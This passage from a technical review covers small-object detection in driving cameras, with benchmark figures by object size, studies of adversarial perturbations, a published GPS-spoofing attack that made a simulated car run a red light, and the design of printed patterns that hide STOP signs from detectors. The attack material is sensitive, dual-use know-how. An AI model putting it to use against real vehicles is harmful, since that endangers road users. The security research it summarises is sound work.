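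Running the detector only on tiles that seem useful does not always save time. Riyadh, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Gated SAHI*, used a light network to choose which regions to tile. On 128 everyday photographs, this was slower than tiling the whole image and reduced mAP from 0.757 to 0.660. On three selected images, it ran 3.4 times as fast on average, with the largest savings where objects were sparse. A rural road with a sign 100 m away might be such a scene, but the light network would have to select the region containing the tiny sign before the detector could examine it.

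### Magnifying the distance

A telephoto camera adds pixels only where the road is farthest away. Matching the detail of the 30° lens across the whole 60° view would take 4.6 times as many pixels, whereas adding a second camera with the same sensor only doubles them. Becker and colleagues found that recall for objects of a given size in the network's input did not depend on the input resolution. This suggests that pixels from a longer lens should help detection at least as much as pixels from a larger image, although they did not test a longer lens. The detector still has to process two streams, and the software has to match objects between them.

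Ewen and colleagues built Telescope, a detector that imitates a telephoto lens in software. It uses a low-resolution copy of the frame to estimate where the distant objects are, then warps the full image to enlarge that area and shrink its surroundings. For objects beyond 250 m, it reached an mAP of 0.326, 76% higher than the 0.185 of the best existing method they tested.

Most of that improvement came from a stronger pretrained image encoder and a training method that deliberately distorts the correct boxes and has the network repair them. With these but without the warp, the network already scored 0.292. The warp raised the score by 0.03 beyond 250 m but lowered it by 0.08 within 50 m, because nearby objects now had fewer pixels. AP for signs fell from 0.617 to 0.568. This may be because signs stand beside the road, so they move towards the edge of the frame as the truck approaches, into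 the area that the warp shrinks.

### Changing what the network learns from

Better training can help without slowing the car's computer at all. Wang, Yang and colleagues replaced IoU with a measure that depends on how far apart two boxes are instead of how much they overlap. They treat each box as a bell-shaped cloud around its centre, with a spread proportional to its width and height. The Wasserstein distance W between two such clouds, roughly the effort of moving one onto the other, reduces to

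W² = (Δx)² + (Δy)² + (Δw/2)² + (Δh/2)²,

where Δx and Δy are the differences between the centres, and Δw and Δh the differences in width and height. The normalised Wasserstein distance is

NWD = e^(−W/C),

with C set to the average object size in the dataset. It equals 1 for identical boxes and falls smoothly towards 0.

With C = 12.8 pixels, as in AI-TOD, an error of two pixels both horizontally and vertically gives an NWD of 0.80 whatever the size of the box. For the 12-pixel sign midway between anchors, the nearest anchors have an NWD of 0.64. This is well above the lower threshold of 0.3, so the best of them now counts as a match.

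On AI-TOD, the new measure raised the AP of Faster R-CNN from 0.111 to 0.176. When Wang, Yang and colleagues used it in only one step at a time, it added 0.050 in label assignment, 0.013 in the loss and 0.008 in duplicate removal. This suggests that, of the three steps, relying on IoU in label assignment lowers AP by far the most. The result may not carry over in full to detectors without anchors, or to driving, where signs vary more in size than objects in aerial images do.

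Another change to the loss deals with rare examples. Yellow and unlit traffic lights seldom appear in recordings, so ViTLR, the network in *Video-based Traffic Light Recognition*, uses focal loss, which multiplies each example's contribution by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the network gives to the labelled class. With γ = 2, an easy light at p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, while a hard one at p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.25. This should also help with distant lights, because they are usually hard to classify. However, focal loss also gives more weight to wrongly labelled lights, because the network tends to give their labels a low probability.

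### Combining frames

ViTLR also uses the current frame and the two before it to detect the lights in the current one. It reached an mAP of 0.796 at 25 frames per second on the Rockchip chip, ahead of the single-frame methods in the comparison. Its architecture also differs from theirs, so the extra frames may account for only part of the lead.

Earlier frames help because noise and blur vary between frames, and because an LED lamp that is dark in one exposure may be lit in another. If the noise in each frame is independent, averaging three frames reduces it by a factor of about 1.7. The change in the lamp's apparent size hardly helps, since the test videos have 15 frames per second, so three frames span 0.13 s, in which a car at 35 mph moves only about 2 m. The drawback of using earlier frames is that when a light changes, two of the three frames briefly still show the old colour.

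### Knowing where to look, and an attack on it

Systems besides Apollo also use a map to predict where a traffic light will appear in the image, a common strategy according to *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025). The map also helps pick out the light that applies to the car's own lane. Simple rules for this, such as choosing the largest and highest light, often fail at complex junctions.

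A 640 × 640 pixel crop from the example camera's full frame is a third of the frame's width, but a lamp at 100 m still spans 5 pixels in it. Shrinking the whole frame to the same width would reduce the lamp to less than 2 pixels. The crop also contains fewer things that resemble a traffic light.

To predict where a lamp will appear in the image, the car has to know its own position. If its estimate is wrong by e metres to the side, the expected position of a lamp at distance D shifts by fe/D pixels. For the example camera, a sideways error of 1 m shifts the expected position of a lamp 50 m away by 33 pixels, more than three times the lamp's width in the image. If that lamp is 4 m above the camera, an error of 1 m forwards or backwards shifts the expected position by only about 3 pixels. A larger crop tolerates larger errors but is more likely to contain another light.

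In *Fooling Perception via Location*, Tang, Shen and Chen (2021) showed that an attacker can exploit this without touching the light or the camera. Civilian GPS signals carry no proof of their origin, so an attacker can imitate them and give a receiver a false position. In a simulator, the researchers moved the GPS position of a car running Apollo a few metres to the side as it approached a junction, and the crop moved with it.

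They tested two situations. In one, the light at the junction was red and the light at the next junction was green. The false position pushed the red light out of the crop but kept the green one inside, and the car drove through the red. In the other, the light ahead was green and the crop contained no light. The detector reported "unknown", and the car stopped at the green light because its map showed a signal that the camera had not confirmed. With the best settings, each attack succeeded in all five runs.

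Without the attack, the car detected the correct light every time, so ordinary weakness at range did not cause these failures. The car ran the red light only because the detector correctly recognised a second, more distant lamp. A detector too weak to find that lamp would have reported "unknown" and stopped the car, so better detection of small objects can make this particular attack easier.

The attack that makes a car run a red light also works only if the shift is the right size and the false signal comes at the right time. When the shift was too small, the red light remained in the crop, and when it was too large, both lights left the crop and the car stopped. If the false signal came too late, the car had already decided to stop. If it came too early, the car steered to correct a nonexistent error and could leave the road before reaching the junction. The team found workable settings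 by trying many combinations on one simulated road with one driving system.

The simulated car also relied on GPS alone. Most driverless cars combine GPS with lidar, which makes their position harder to falsify, although Tang and colleagues cite earlier work that shifted such a combined estimate by as much as 10 m. A camera can also help catch a sideways error, because the lane markings show where the car is in its lane. In *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues built such a check and tested it in a simulator and on recorded drives.

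## Small objects in tests: clean, noisy and attacked images

A standard detector scores less than half as well on small objects as on large ones, even on unaltered images. Researchers have also measured this gap on images with blur and similar damage, and on images that an attacker has altered. Comparing the three sets of results gives a rough idea of how much an attack adds to the existing weakness.

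### The gap without an attacker

Besides its small class, COCO has a medium class, for objects up to 96 × 96 pixels, and a large one. On the example camera, a 0.75 m STOP sign changes from small to medium at 39 m and becomes large only within 13 m. A car at 35 mph needs 28 m to stop even if it brakes hard, so scores on large objects are a poor measure of whether it will stop in time.

The table gives AP by object size on unaltered COCO images. The first row is a baseline from *RCNet* (2021), a paper on feature pyramids. The second is from *MMDetection* (2019), which introduced a widely used library of ready-made detectors. The last two are from *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023). ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are backbones, the part of a detector that turns the image into grids of features, and the number in each name is how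 many layers it has.

| Detector | All sizes | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 0.374 | 0.212 | 0.410 | 0.481 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 0.385 | 0.223 | 0.430 | 0.498 |
| FCOS, ResNet-50 | 0.419 | 0.264 | 0.455 | 0.544 |
| DN-DETR, ResNet-50 | 0.414 | 0.194 | 0.456 | 0.620 |

FCOS and DN-DETR have almost the same overall AP, but FCOS scores a third higher on small objects. Li and colleagues say DN-DETR is strong on large objects probably because it makes its predictions from a single grid. An engineer who compared only overall AP could not tell which model handles distant signs better.

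These scores are averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The stricter thresholds are especially difficult to meet for small boxes, so part of the gap comes from slightly misplaced boxes rather than missed objects.

Results on small objects are worse in traffic images than on COCO. *DRAFE* (Agbobli et al., 2026) lists the results of a track of the 2026 AI City Challenge, a competition where teams had to detect fine-grained classes of traffic objects in cities that differed from those in training. The winning team scored 0.611 on large objects, 0.304 on medium ones and 0.092 on small ones. The other eight teams listed all scored below 0.08 on small objects. The organisers did not break the scores down by class or type of error, so the results do not show whether the detectors missed the small objects, misplaced the boxes or confused similar classes.

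The detector that Agbobli et al. entered had an AP of 0.057 on small objects but an average recall of 0.213. False alarms don't lower recall, so these scores suggest that the detector produced correct boxes for a fair number of small objects but ranked them among or below many wrong ones. In a car, a confidence threshold high enough to remove the false alarms would also remove many of the correct boxes.

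The COCO class of small objects is very broad, since it includes both a sign 30 pixels wide and one 8 pixels wide. SODA, a pair of datasets for small-object detection, divides it at areas of 144 and 400 square pixels, or 12 × 12 and 20 × 20. The driving half, SODA-D, has 24,828 traffic images with 278,433 labelled objects in nine classes, according to *Reviving the Discarded High-Resolution Feature for Transformer-Based Tiny Object Detection* (2026). On the aerial half, SODA-A, the detector in *Adaptive Spectrum-Aware Feature Disentangled Network for Small Object Detection* (2026) had these scores:

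| SODA size class | Area in square pixels | Distance of a 0.75 m sign, example camera | AP on SODA-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely small | up to 144 | beyond 104 m | 0.155 |
| Relatively small | 144 to 400 | 62 to 104 m | 0.337 |
| Generally small | 400 to 1,024 | 39 to 62 m | 0.504 |
| Normal | above 1,024 | under 39 m | 0.456 |

SODA-A contains objects photographed from the air, so the distances only show how far away objects of these sizes would be on a road. The score falls by more than two thirds within the range defined as small in COCO. The largest size class scores slightly worse than the one below it, so size is not the only thing that makes an object hard to detect.

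*Generalized Small Object Detection* (2026) introduces another benchmark of mostly tiny objects, on which the drop is even steeper. Faster R-CNN scored 0.845 on medium objects, 0.590 on small, 0.305 on tiny and 0.050 on very tiny. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) reports a similar spread for off-the-shelf detectors. All of them scored at least 0.58 on people who were large in the image, but none scored above 0.10 on small objects seen from the air, even after extra training.

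Scores by distance are rarer. Ewen and colleagues report one, 0.326 for objects beyond 250 m, but it combines different types of object. On the example camera, a truck 2.5 m wide is about 42 pixels wide at 100 m, while the STOP sign is 12, so a good score at a given distance may come mostly from detecting vehicles.

### Ordinary noise

Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Onion*, studied what happens when the image is damaged but nobody is attacking it. They tested 45 versions of six open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever objects a text prompt names. They damaged COCO photographs in three ways: pixelation, which shrinks the image and enlarges it again; simulated turbulence, like the shimmer above a hot road; and motion blur. Their main measure is the share of the clean score that survives,

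R = AP on damaged images / AP on clean images.

Pixelation lowered the score of one version of the detector GLIP from 0.466 to 0.262 (R = 0.56), and that of a version of the faster YOLO-World from 0.454 to 0.101 (R = 0.22).

Under all three kinds of damage, objects of at least 96 × 96 pixels kept a larger share of their score than objects of at most 32 × 32. This is unsurprising for pixelation. In the main comparison by size, Pathak and colleagues shrank the image to an eighth of its width and height before enlarging it again, which left 12 pixels of detail across a 96-pixel object and only 4 across a 32-pixel one. This has much the same effect as moving every object eight times farther away, and the result largely repeats the gap on clean images.

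Turbulence and blur are a better test of whether detection of small objects is fragile, because they do not remove pixels in this way. But the same amount of blur covers a larger fraction of a small object, so a detector can do worse on small objects in blurred images even if it has no special weakness on them.

STOP signs, parking meters and toilets were among the COCO classes that detectors found most easily under pixelation. Classes with larger objects on average tended to hold up better (the correlation was 0.52), and Pathak and colleagues suggest that some classes do well because their objects usually appear alone. The result for STOP signs may not carry over to driving, because someone who photographs a STOP sign is probably standing near it, whereas a forward camera first records the sign from far away, on a street full of other objects.

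Robustness also depended on the number of objects in the image. Detectors were very robust with only one object, got worse above three, and levelled off at around ten. Overlap between objects made hardly any difference. A busy junction is therefore a hard case, because it contains many objects and most of the signs and lamps are small.

The share of small objects in a dataset does not fully predict how much detectors' scores fall. About 42% of the objects in COCO are small, against about 58% in LVIS, which labels many more classes in the same photographs. Detectors lost similar shares of their scores on both. On ODinW-13, a collection of other image sets where about 10% of objects are small, they kept nearly twice as large a share of their scores under heavy pixelation. ODinW-13 images also tend to contain fewer objects, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

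### An attack built on other detectors

Nguyen and colleagues' survey has the most direct comparison of attacks by object size. They used EBAD, an attack that builds one alteration against several source models at once. The alteration covers the whole image but is hard to notice, because it changes each colour value by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 4% of the range.

The experiment had four steps:

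1. They took the 5,000 images of the COCO validation set and built an alteration for each one, using Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 and YOLOv3 with the Darknet-53 backbone as source models.
2. While building it, the attack could check its progress up to ten times on a third detector, RetinaNet with ResNet-50.
3. They ran other detectors on the finished images. They count 26 of these, although their table of results lists 23, including the three that the attack had used.
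4. They calculated the drop in AP as a percentage of each detector's score on clean images, separately for small, medium and large objects.

They repeated this with two other sets of source models. As a control, they added random noise with the same limit of 10 per pixel. The table shows part of the results for the first set, as percentage drops. The columns for all sizes count any match with an IoU of at least 0.5, while the columns by size average over that threshold and stricter ones.

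| Detector | Noise, all sizes | Attack, all sizes | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 5.3 | 15.1 | 27.2 | 16.9 | 13.5 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 (source model) | 2.8 | 21.6 | 20.8 | 17.7 | 22.4 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet-V2 | 2.4 | 7.0 | 15.1 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 16.6 | 28.0 | 17.6 | 17.5 |
| RTMDet-L | 3.8 | 7.4 | 17.1 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| GLIP, Swin-L | 1.9 | 4.3 | 13.0 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
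| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 11.9 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

In all 20 detectors that were not used to create the attack, detection performance fell by a larger percentage for small objects than for large ones. Newer detectors such as Grounding DINO lost less performance overall, but the ratio of small-object loss to large-object loss was greater. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that small objects are "significantly more vulnerable to adversarial attacks", and call for defences designed for small objects.

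### Percentages and points

Faster R-CNN's AP on small objects is less than half its AP on large ones, so the same loss in AP points is a percentage drop more than twice as large for small objects. Whether detection gets worse for small objects than for large ones therefore depends partly on whether the loss is measured in points or as a percentage.

The absolute losses for Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 can be calculated from the clean scores in *RCNet*. For small objects, a loss of 0.079 from 0.212 is 37.26%, the same figure as in the survey, and the medium and large scores match just as closely. The next table covers the survey's three sets of source models.

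| Source models | Drop, small | Drop, large | AP lost, small | AP lost, medium | AP lost, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 and GLIP | 24.5% | 11.2% | 0.052 | 0.063 | 0.054 |
| Faster R-CNN itself and YOLOv3 | 37.3% | 27.7% | 0.079 | 0.112 | 0.133 |
| Faster R-CNN itself, YOLOv3, FCOS and SSD | 41.0% | 33.1% | 0.087 | 0.143 | 0.159 |

In absolute terms, small objects lost the least in every row. The difference is negligible in the weakest attack and large in the strongest.

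Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 was never a source model, so it is a fairer example of a transfer attack. Its relative drops were 27.2% for small objects, 16.9% for medium and 13.5% for large. Using the clean scores from *MMDetection*, these are absolute drops of about 0.06 for small objects and 0.07 for medium and large ones. The absolute figures are approximate because the survey used a later version of the library, and *CE-FPN* (2021) notes that detectors scored higher in version 2.0 than in version 1.0. But the three absolute drops are nearly equal, and a small correction would not make them evidence of a special weakness on small objects.

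For Grounding DINO, small objects almost certainly lost more AP than large ones in absolute as well as percentage terms, so the survey's conclusion does not depend on its use of percentages. AP cannot exceed 1, so the 1.46% drop on large objects is at most 0.015. The 11.89% drop on small objects is larger than that if their clean AP is above 0.12, and even the 2019 version of Faster R-CNN scores 0.22 on small objects.

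Whether an attack appears to do more harm at long or short range depends on how the loss is measured. Suppose an attack reduces the share of frames in which a car detects a sign from 40% to 30% at 100 m, and from 90% to 80% at 20 m. The absolute loss is 10 percentage points at both distances. The relative loss is greater at long range, where the car loses a quarter of its detections, than at short range, where it loses a ninth. But misses increase by only a sixth at long range, while they double at short range. The absolute loss is also limited by the starting score, so a detector that scores 0.2 on small objects cannot lose more than 0.2, however strong the attack is.

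For a car, extra misses per hundred frames are probably the most useful of these measures, because they directly affect whether the tracker gets enough detections in a row. AP is only a stand-in for them. In AP, the ordinary gap between small and large objects is much larger than the effect of the transfer attack. Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 scores about 0.28 lower on small objects than on large ones without an attack, and the attack lowers the score by another 0.06. Its score on large objects under attack (about 0.43) is still almost twice its score on small objects without one.

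### When the attacker has the detector

In the first experiment, YOLOv3 with Darknet-53 showed no particular weakness on small objects, losing 20.8% on them and 22.4% on large ones. It was also one of the two source models, and the survey's results with other sets of source models suggest that the two facts are related.

As an unseen detector in the first set, FCOS with ResNet-50 lost 20.8% on small objects and 11.1% on large ones. As a source model in the four-model set, it lost 30.6% and 30.1%, so the gap almost vanished. GLIP with the Swin-T backbone lost 14.1% on small objects and 6.3% on large ones as an unseen detector, and 22.0% and 13.7% as a source model, so the ratio of small-object to large-object loss fell from 2.2 to 1.6.

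One likely explanation is that small objects tend to have low confidence scores, so even an alteration designed for another network can push them below the threshold or down the ranking. Large objects usually have higher scores, so an attack must fit the detector more closely to remove them. If so, small objects would be especially vulnerable mostly when attacks are weak. The FCOS result is only suggestive, though, because the four-model attack was stronger in general.

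Li and colleagues tested much stronger attacks. Their white-box attacks take 20 steps and change each colour value by at most 4 out of 255, less than half the survey's limit. The version in the table aims to make the detector assign wrong classes. They ran it on ordinary detectors and on adversarially trained ones, whose training included attacked images.

| Detector | Small, clean → attacked | Medium, clean → attacked | Large, clean → attacked |
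|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ordinary | 0.243 → 0.000 | 0.441 → 0.000 | 0.526 → 0.001 |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 0.150 → 0.056 | 0.324 → 0.149 | 0.407 → 0.222 |
| FCOS, adversarially trained | 0.164 → 0.064 | 0.332 → 0.160 | 0.408 → 0.224 |
| DN-DETR, adversarially trained | 0.125 → 0.053 | 0.341 → 0.177 | 0.496 → 0.267 |

Under attack, object size made no practical difference to the ordinary detector, because the attack removed almost every correct detection. An attacker who knows the network and can alter the whole image does not need the object to be small.

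The adversarially trained detectors show the same pattern as the survey. Under attack, Faster R-CNN lost a larger share of its score on small objects (63%) than on large ones (45%), but a smaller absolute amount (0.094 against 0.185). Its attacked score on small objects was only 0.056, which is poor however the loss is measured.

Li and colleagues conclude that a detector's robustness at each object size depends on its clean accuracy at that size, and their results fit this well. The lowest clean scores in the table, between 0.125 and 0.164, are all for small objects, and detectors keep about 40% of those scores under attack. They keep about half of clean scores around 0.33 and about 55% of those above 0.4. Pathak and colleagues found something similar for ordinary image damage, where detectors with higher clean scores generally kept a larger share of them.

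If this is right, small objects are vulnerable because they are hard to detect, and anything that made them easier to detect would also help under attack. But small objects are always harder for these detectors, so we can't separate the effect of size from the effect of difficulty with this data. A better test would compare small objects with large ones that are equally hard to detect, such as partly hidden ones. Researchers could also apply Becker and colleagues' method of lowering the resolution of large objects to attacked images.

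### What random noise would have done

The survey's random-noise control helps show how much of the damage could occur without an attacker. For Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101, random noise lowered the overall score by 5.3%, about a third of the drop under attack. For Grounding DINO with Swin-B, noise lowered it by 2.5% and the attack by 4.1%, so more than half of the attack's effect on this detector could come from ordinary sensitivity to noise.

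Nguyen and colleagues report the effect of noise only for all object sizes together, so the argument that small objects are especially vulnerable to attacks is incomplete. If noise affected the different sizes in the same proportions as the attack did, noise alone would lower Grounding DINO's score on small objects by about 7%, out of the 11.9% drop in the table. If noise affected all sizes equally, it would lower that score by only 2.5%, and most of the drop would be adversarial. The standard COCO scoring software reports AP by size automatically, so adding the missing results would take very little work.

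Noise explains the effect of white-box attacks much less well. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (2026) compares attacks with ordinary disturbances on PASCAL VOC, an older set of everyday photographs. At strengths of 2 or less, attacks reduced AP substantially while disturbances did no harm. At a strength of 4, every attack brought AP close to zero. The paper does not break these results down by object size, but together with the near-zero scores in Li and colleagues' experiment, they leave little doubt that a well-fitted attack does damage that noise of the same strength does not.

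The evidence that small objects have a separate vulnerability to adversarial attacks is weakest for transfer attacks, because noise explains a good part of the damage they do. An attacker without access to a carmaker's software would have to use transfer attacks.

### From photographs to road signs

COCO consists of everyday photographs, and its small objects include cups, books and birds as well as traffic lights. A distant sign may be easier to detect than the average COCO object of the same size because it has a fixed shape and strong colours. It may also be harder, because COCO photographs are rarely taken through a windscreen or with a vibrating camera, and they rarely show objects that the photographer was not interested in.

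How these attacks change the image matters more. EBAD can alter every pixel, including those of the pole, trees and sky that fall in the same one or two grid cells as a distant sign. Someone who puts a pattern on the sign controls only the sign's pixels, about 150 at 100 m on the example camera. The digital results may therefore exaggerate how vulnerable a small sign is to a printed pattern.

The survey also tested two attacks confined to part of the image, again without dividing the results by object size. When the attacker had full knowledge of Faster R-CNN, these attacks lowered its overall score by 6.4% and 20.0%, compared with 55.6% for the strongest whole-image attack. The weaker one, DPatch, normally runs for at least 1,000 steps but ran for only ten here, so its result is not a fair measure of how much a patch can lower the score.

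Wang and colleagues weighted their 2023 attack on STOP signs towards the small sizes at which a sign appears for most of a car's approach, so Nguyen and colleagues slightly overstated the gap when they wrote in 2024 that they knew of no research specifically on attacks against small objects. The closest later work concerns cars seen from above, which are often small in the image. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) still describes overhead detection as a "relatively underexplored attack surface". However, cars in a car park stay nearly the same size in the images from a drone overhead, while a pattern on a road sign has to keep working as the sign grows from 10 pixels to 100.

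## Attacks that hide a sign

A printed pattern hides a STOP sign from an approaching car only if it keeps the detector's confidence below the detection threshold while the sign grows from about 10 pixels wide to over 100 in the camera image. In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether any pattern could do this. Later teams reported hiding signs in more than half of video frames, at distances of up to 30 m. In some of those frames, the detector would have missed an unaltered sign too, and the share of such frames grows with the distance a test covers.

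### Minimising the detector's confidence

The attacker designs the pattern on a computer, using a copy of a detector. Wang and colleagues reduce the published attacks to one formula. The attacker looks for the pattern p that minimises

E[ L( M(p, O, s, B) ) ].

O is an image of the sign, s is its size in pixels and B is a background photograph. M is the picture made by putting the pattern on the sign, scaling the sign to size s and pasting it into the background. The loss, L, rises with the detector's confidence that a sign is present. E is the average over many random sizes, and in most attacks also over random angles, lighting and backgrounds. This averaging method is called expectation over transformation, applied here to a detector instead of a classifier.

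The software lowers this average in small steps, as in an attack on a digital image, but bases each step on a batch of randomly varied pictures.

The loss has to cover every box that could report the sign. YOLOv2, the detector that Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, attacked, divides the image into 19 × 19 cells and predicts five boxes in each, 1,805 in all. One surviving box is enough for a detection, so the team used the highest score as the loss:

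L = max P(i, j),

where P(i, j) is the probability of a STOP sign in box j of cell i. Each step then pushes down whichever box is currently the most confident.

A low average confidence does not guarantee that the sign stays hidden in most frames. Suppose the detection threshold is 0.5 and there are two views, one near and one far. A pattern that leaves scores of 0.6 and 0.1 has an average of 0.35, and one that leaves 0.45 in both views has an average of 0.45. Minimising the average selects the first pattern, even though only the second hides the sign in both views. The range of sizes that the attacker samples matters for the same reason, because low scores in far views can offset high scores in near ones.

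### What distance does to a pattern

Distance helps the attacker because a far sign already has a low score, so the pattern needs to lower it only a little. But distance also blurs the pattern. On the example camera, by the pinhole formula, a detail 2 cm wide on the sign covers 1.3 pixels at 25 m and less than one pixel beyond 33 m. Each pixel then mixes several colours of the pattern, and a fine mosaic of red and green turns into an even brown.

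A pattern for long range needs coarse blocks of colour, since a block 15 cm wide covers only 2.5 pixels at 100 m. About 25 blocks of that size fit on a 0.75 m sign, so the attacker has few colours to adjust. Up close, the sign's letters and octagonal edge are sharp, which makes it harder for the same coarse pattern to hide the sign. Many detectors also use different grids to find signs that look large and signs that look small, so one pattern may have to mislead several parts of the network.

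Wang and colleagues showed the conflict between hiding a sign at long range and at close range by testing two patterns against YOLOv2 in a simulator. They optimised the first for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide and the second for signs 30 to 416 pixels wide. The first hid the sign in 81% of frames at 15–20 m but in only 7% at 4–5 m. The second hid it in 99% of frames at 4–5 m but in no more than 6% anywhere between 5 and 20 m.

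### "No need to worry"

In the first tests of printed patterns on a detector, the attack performed poorly. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, photographed STOP signs from a car and altered 100 of the images to fool an early YOLO detector. They used three methods: a single large step, a series of smaller steps, and an older optimisation method called L-BFGS. They printed the cropped signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. The table gives the share of prints the detector found.

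| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Single step | 57% | 29% |
| Repeated steps | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

The two stronger methods roughly halved the detection rate at 0.5 m, but none of the patterns had a visible effect at 1.5 m. If the printed sign filled the width of the sheet, 1.5 m corresponds to about 5 m for a 0.75 m sign, so these patterns would fail even when a car had almost reached a real sign.

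Lu and colleagues also fixed larger prints to a real STOP sign and drove towards it, running the detector on two frames per second. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. In one run it labelled a sign as a sports ball in two frames but detected it correctly in the rest, and they attributed even these errors to low resolution and ordinary detector error. They expected a pattern to work only within a narrow range of distances, in which case a simple majority vote over recent frames would correct the mistake.

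These attacks were weak for this purpose. The team optimised each pattern on a single image, without varying the size or angle. The attack also pushed all the detector's outputs towards zero, including the box coordinates, and Lu and colleagues concede that this directed much of the effort at irrelevant numbers. The resulting patterns were fine-grained, so blur removed them quickly.

Patterns that the team had made to fool a sign classifier were coarser, and one kind worked better from farther away. At 0.5 m, the detector found 47% of signs with this kind of pattern and 67% of plain signs. At 1.5 m, it found 7% and 30%. This part of the test had only 30 images, so the percentages at 1.5 m represent just two signs and nine signs, but they fit the idea that coarse patterns remain effective at longer distances.

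OpenAI replied with an image of a cat that a classifier mislabelled at many scales. At about the same time, Evtimov, Eykholt and others published Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), a method for making signs that fool a classifier from different distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the RP2 team's pictures and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as unaltered ones. Both did worse on signs that appeared small, altered or not, and as the signs got smaller, YOLO stopped detecting them before Faster R-CNN did.

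Lu and colleagues gave several reasons why a classifier should be easier to fool than a detector. The RP2 team had cropped each sign closely and resized the crop to 32 × 32 pixels before classifying it. That removes most of the difference between near and far signs, so the test provided little evidence about the effect of distance. A detector has to find its own box, which is usually a little off, so the pattern's position within the box changes from frame to frame. A detector can also use the sign's surroundings. And a 32 × 32 crop contains so few values that an attacker may need to change only a small number of them.

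The test did not show that detectors were safe, because the RP2 team had not designed those signs to fool a detector. Lu and colleagues acknowledged this, and claimed only that nobody had yet made a pattern that fooled a detector across a wide range of views. They called whether such a pattern could exist a question "of the first importance". The claim in their title, which they qualified with "currently", was out of date within two months. *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, which the RP2 team released in December 2017, described stickers that fooled YOLO, and the full paper followed in 2018.

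### Patterns trained over many distances

To adapt RP2 to detectors, Eykholt and colleagues added simulated changes in the sign's size, position and perspective to the training pictures. Position matters because YOLOv2 uses a different grid cell as the sign moves across the image, and the pattern has to work in every cell. The loss included a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce and another for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The second penalty favours smooth, coarse patterns, which should survive blur better.

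The team tested signs at up to 30 feet (9 m). Stickers on a real STOP sign hid it from YOLOv2 in 85% of video frames in a laboratory and 63.5% outdoors. A poster covering the whole sign hid it in 85.6% of frames in the laboratory and 72.5% outdoors. This answered Lu and colleagues' challenge for short distances, but a car at 35 mph cannot stop within 9 m. The team left tests from moving vehicles to later work.

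Zhao and colleagues extended the range to 25 m and the viewing angle to 60° on either side. Later papers call their attack SIB, after the title *Seeing isn't Believing*. Its loss has three parts:

L = α·C + β·P + c/F.

C is the detector's confidence that a box contains any object, P is the probability that the object is a STOP sign, and α, β and c are weights. F measures how much the pattern changes the features that the network's hidden layers compute for the sign. The last term shrinks as F grows, so the optimisation disturbs these features as well as the final score.

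Their other improvement was to account for the background. They had found that detectors recognize a sign more easily in a place where signs usually appear. Outdoors, an early version of the pattern hid a sign on a pole from YOLOv3 in 53% of frames, and a sign without a pole in 77%. Indoors, the figures were 92% and 100%, respectively. Laboratory results therefore overstate how well an attack works, so the team trained its patterns on street photographs with signs in plausible places. For a sign viewed from straight ahead at 5 to 25 m, this raised the success rate from 31% to 53%. Adding the hidden-layer term raised it to 60%.

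SIB worked better far away than close up. Averaged over four viewing angles, it hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 89% of frames at 20–25 m and in 70% at 10–15 m. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the detector recognising the sign better as it gets closer. They also filmed from a moving car, starting 25 m from the sign. On a straight road, the attack succeeded in 75% of frames at 6 km/h and 72% at 30 km/h. When the car turned left at a crossroads, the attack succeeded in 60–64% of frames.

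Jia and colleagues designed an attack, known as FTE after *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, to hide a 40 km/h speed limit sign from YOLOv5. Its loss function averages 1/(1 − P) over the ten most confident boxes that overlap the sign with an IoU above 0.5, where P is the confidence that the box contains an object. A box with P = 0.9 adds 10 to the sum, compared with 2 for a box with P = 0.5, so the optimisation concentrates on the boxes that are hardest to suppress. A second term limits how far the pattern departs from the ordinary sign. The training pictures include simulated blur and reduced resolution to imitate a camera in a car.

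Small signs were a problem for the attacker here too. The optimisation often failed to settle on a pattern for them, so Jia and colleagues used few such views in training. The sign took up 10 to 50% of the image width in four fifths of the training pictures and 1 to 10% in the rest. With an image 640 pixels wide, the sign is less than 32 pixels wide in only about 9% of the pictures, compared with 77% of frames in the 30 mph approach from 125 m worked out earlier.

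Jia and colleagues report that the attack succeeded in 96.5% of 824 frames on the road, with a car moving at 20 to 30 km/h within 30 m of the sign. The attack was less reliable in their tests at fixed ranges of distance and angle. Its success rate dropped to 50% on a cloudy day at 25–30 m when the camera faced the sign. At night it fell below 70% at 10–15 m, which they attribute to reflections.

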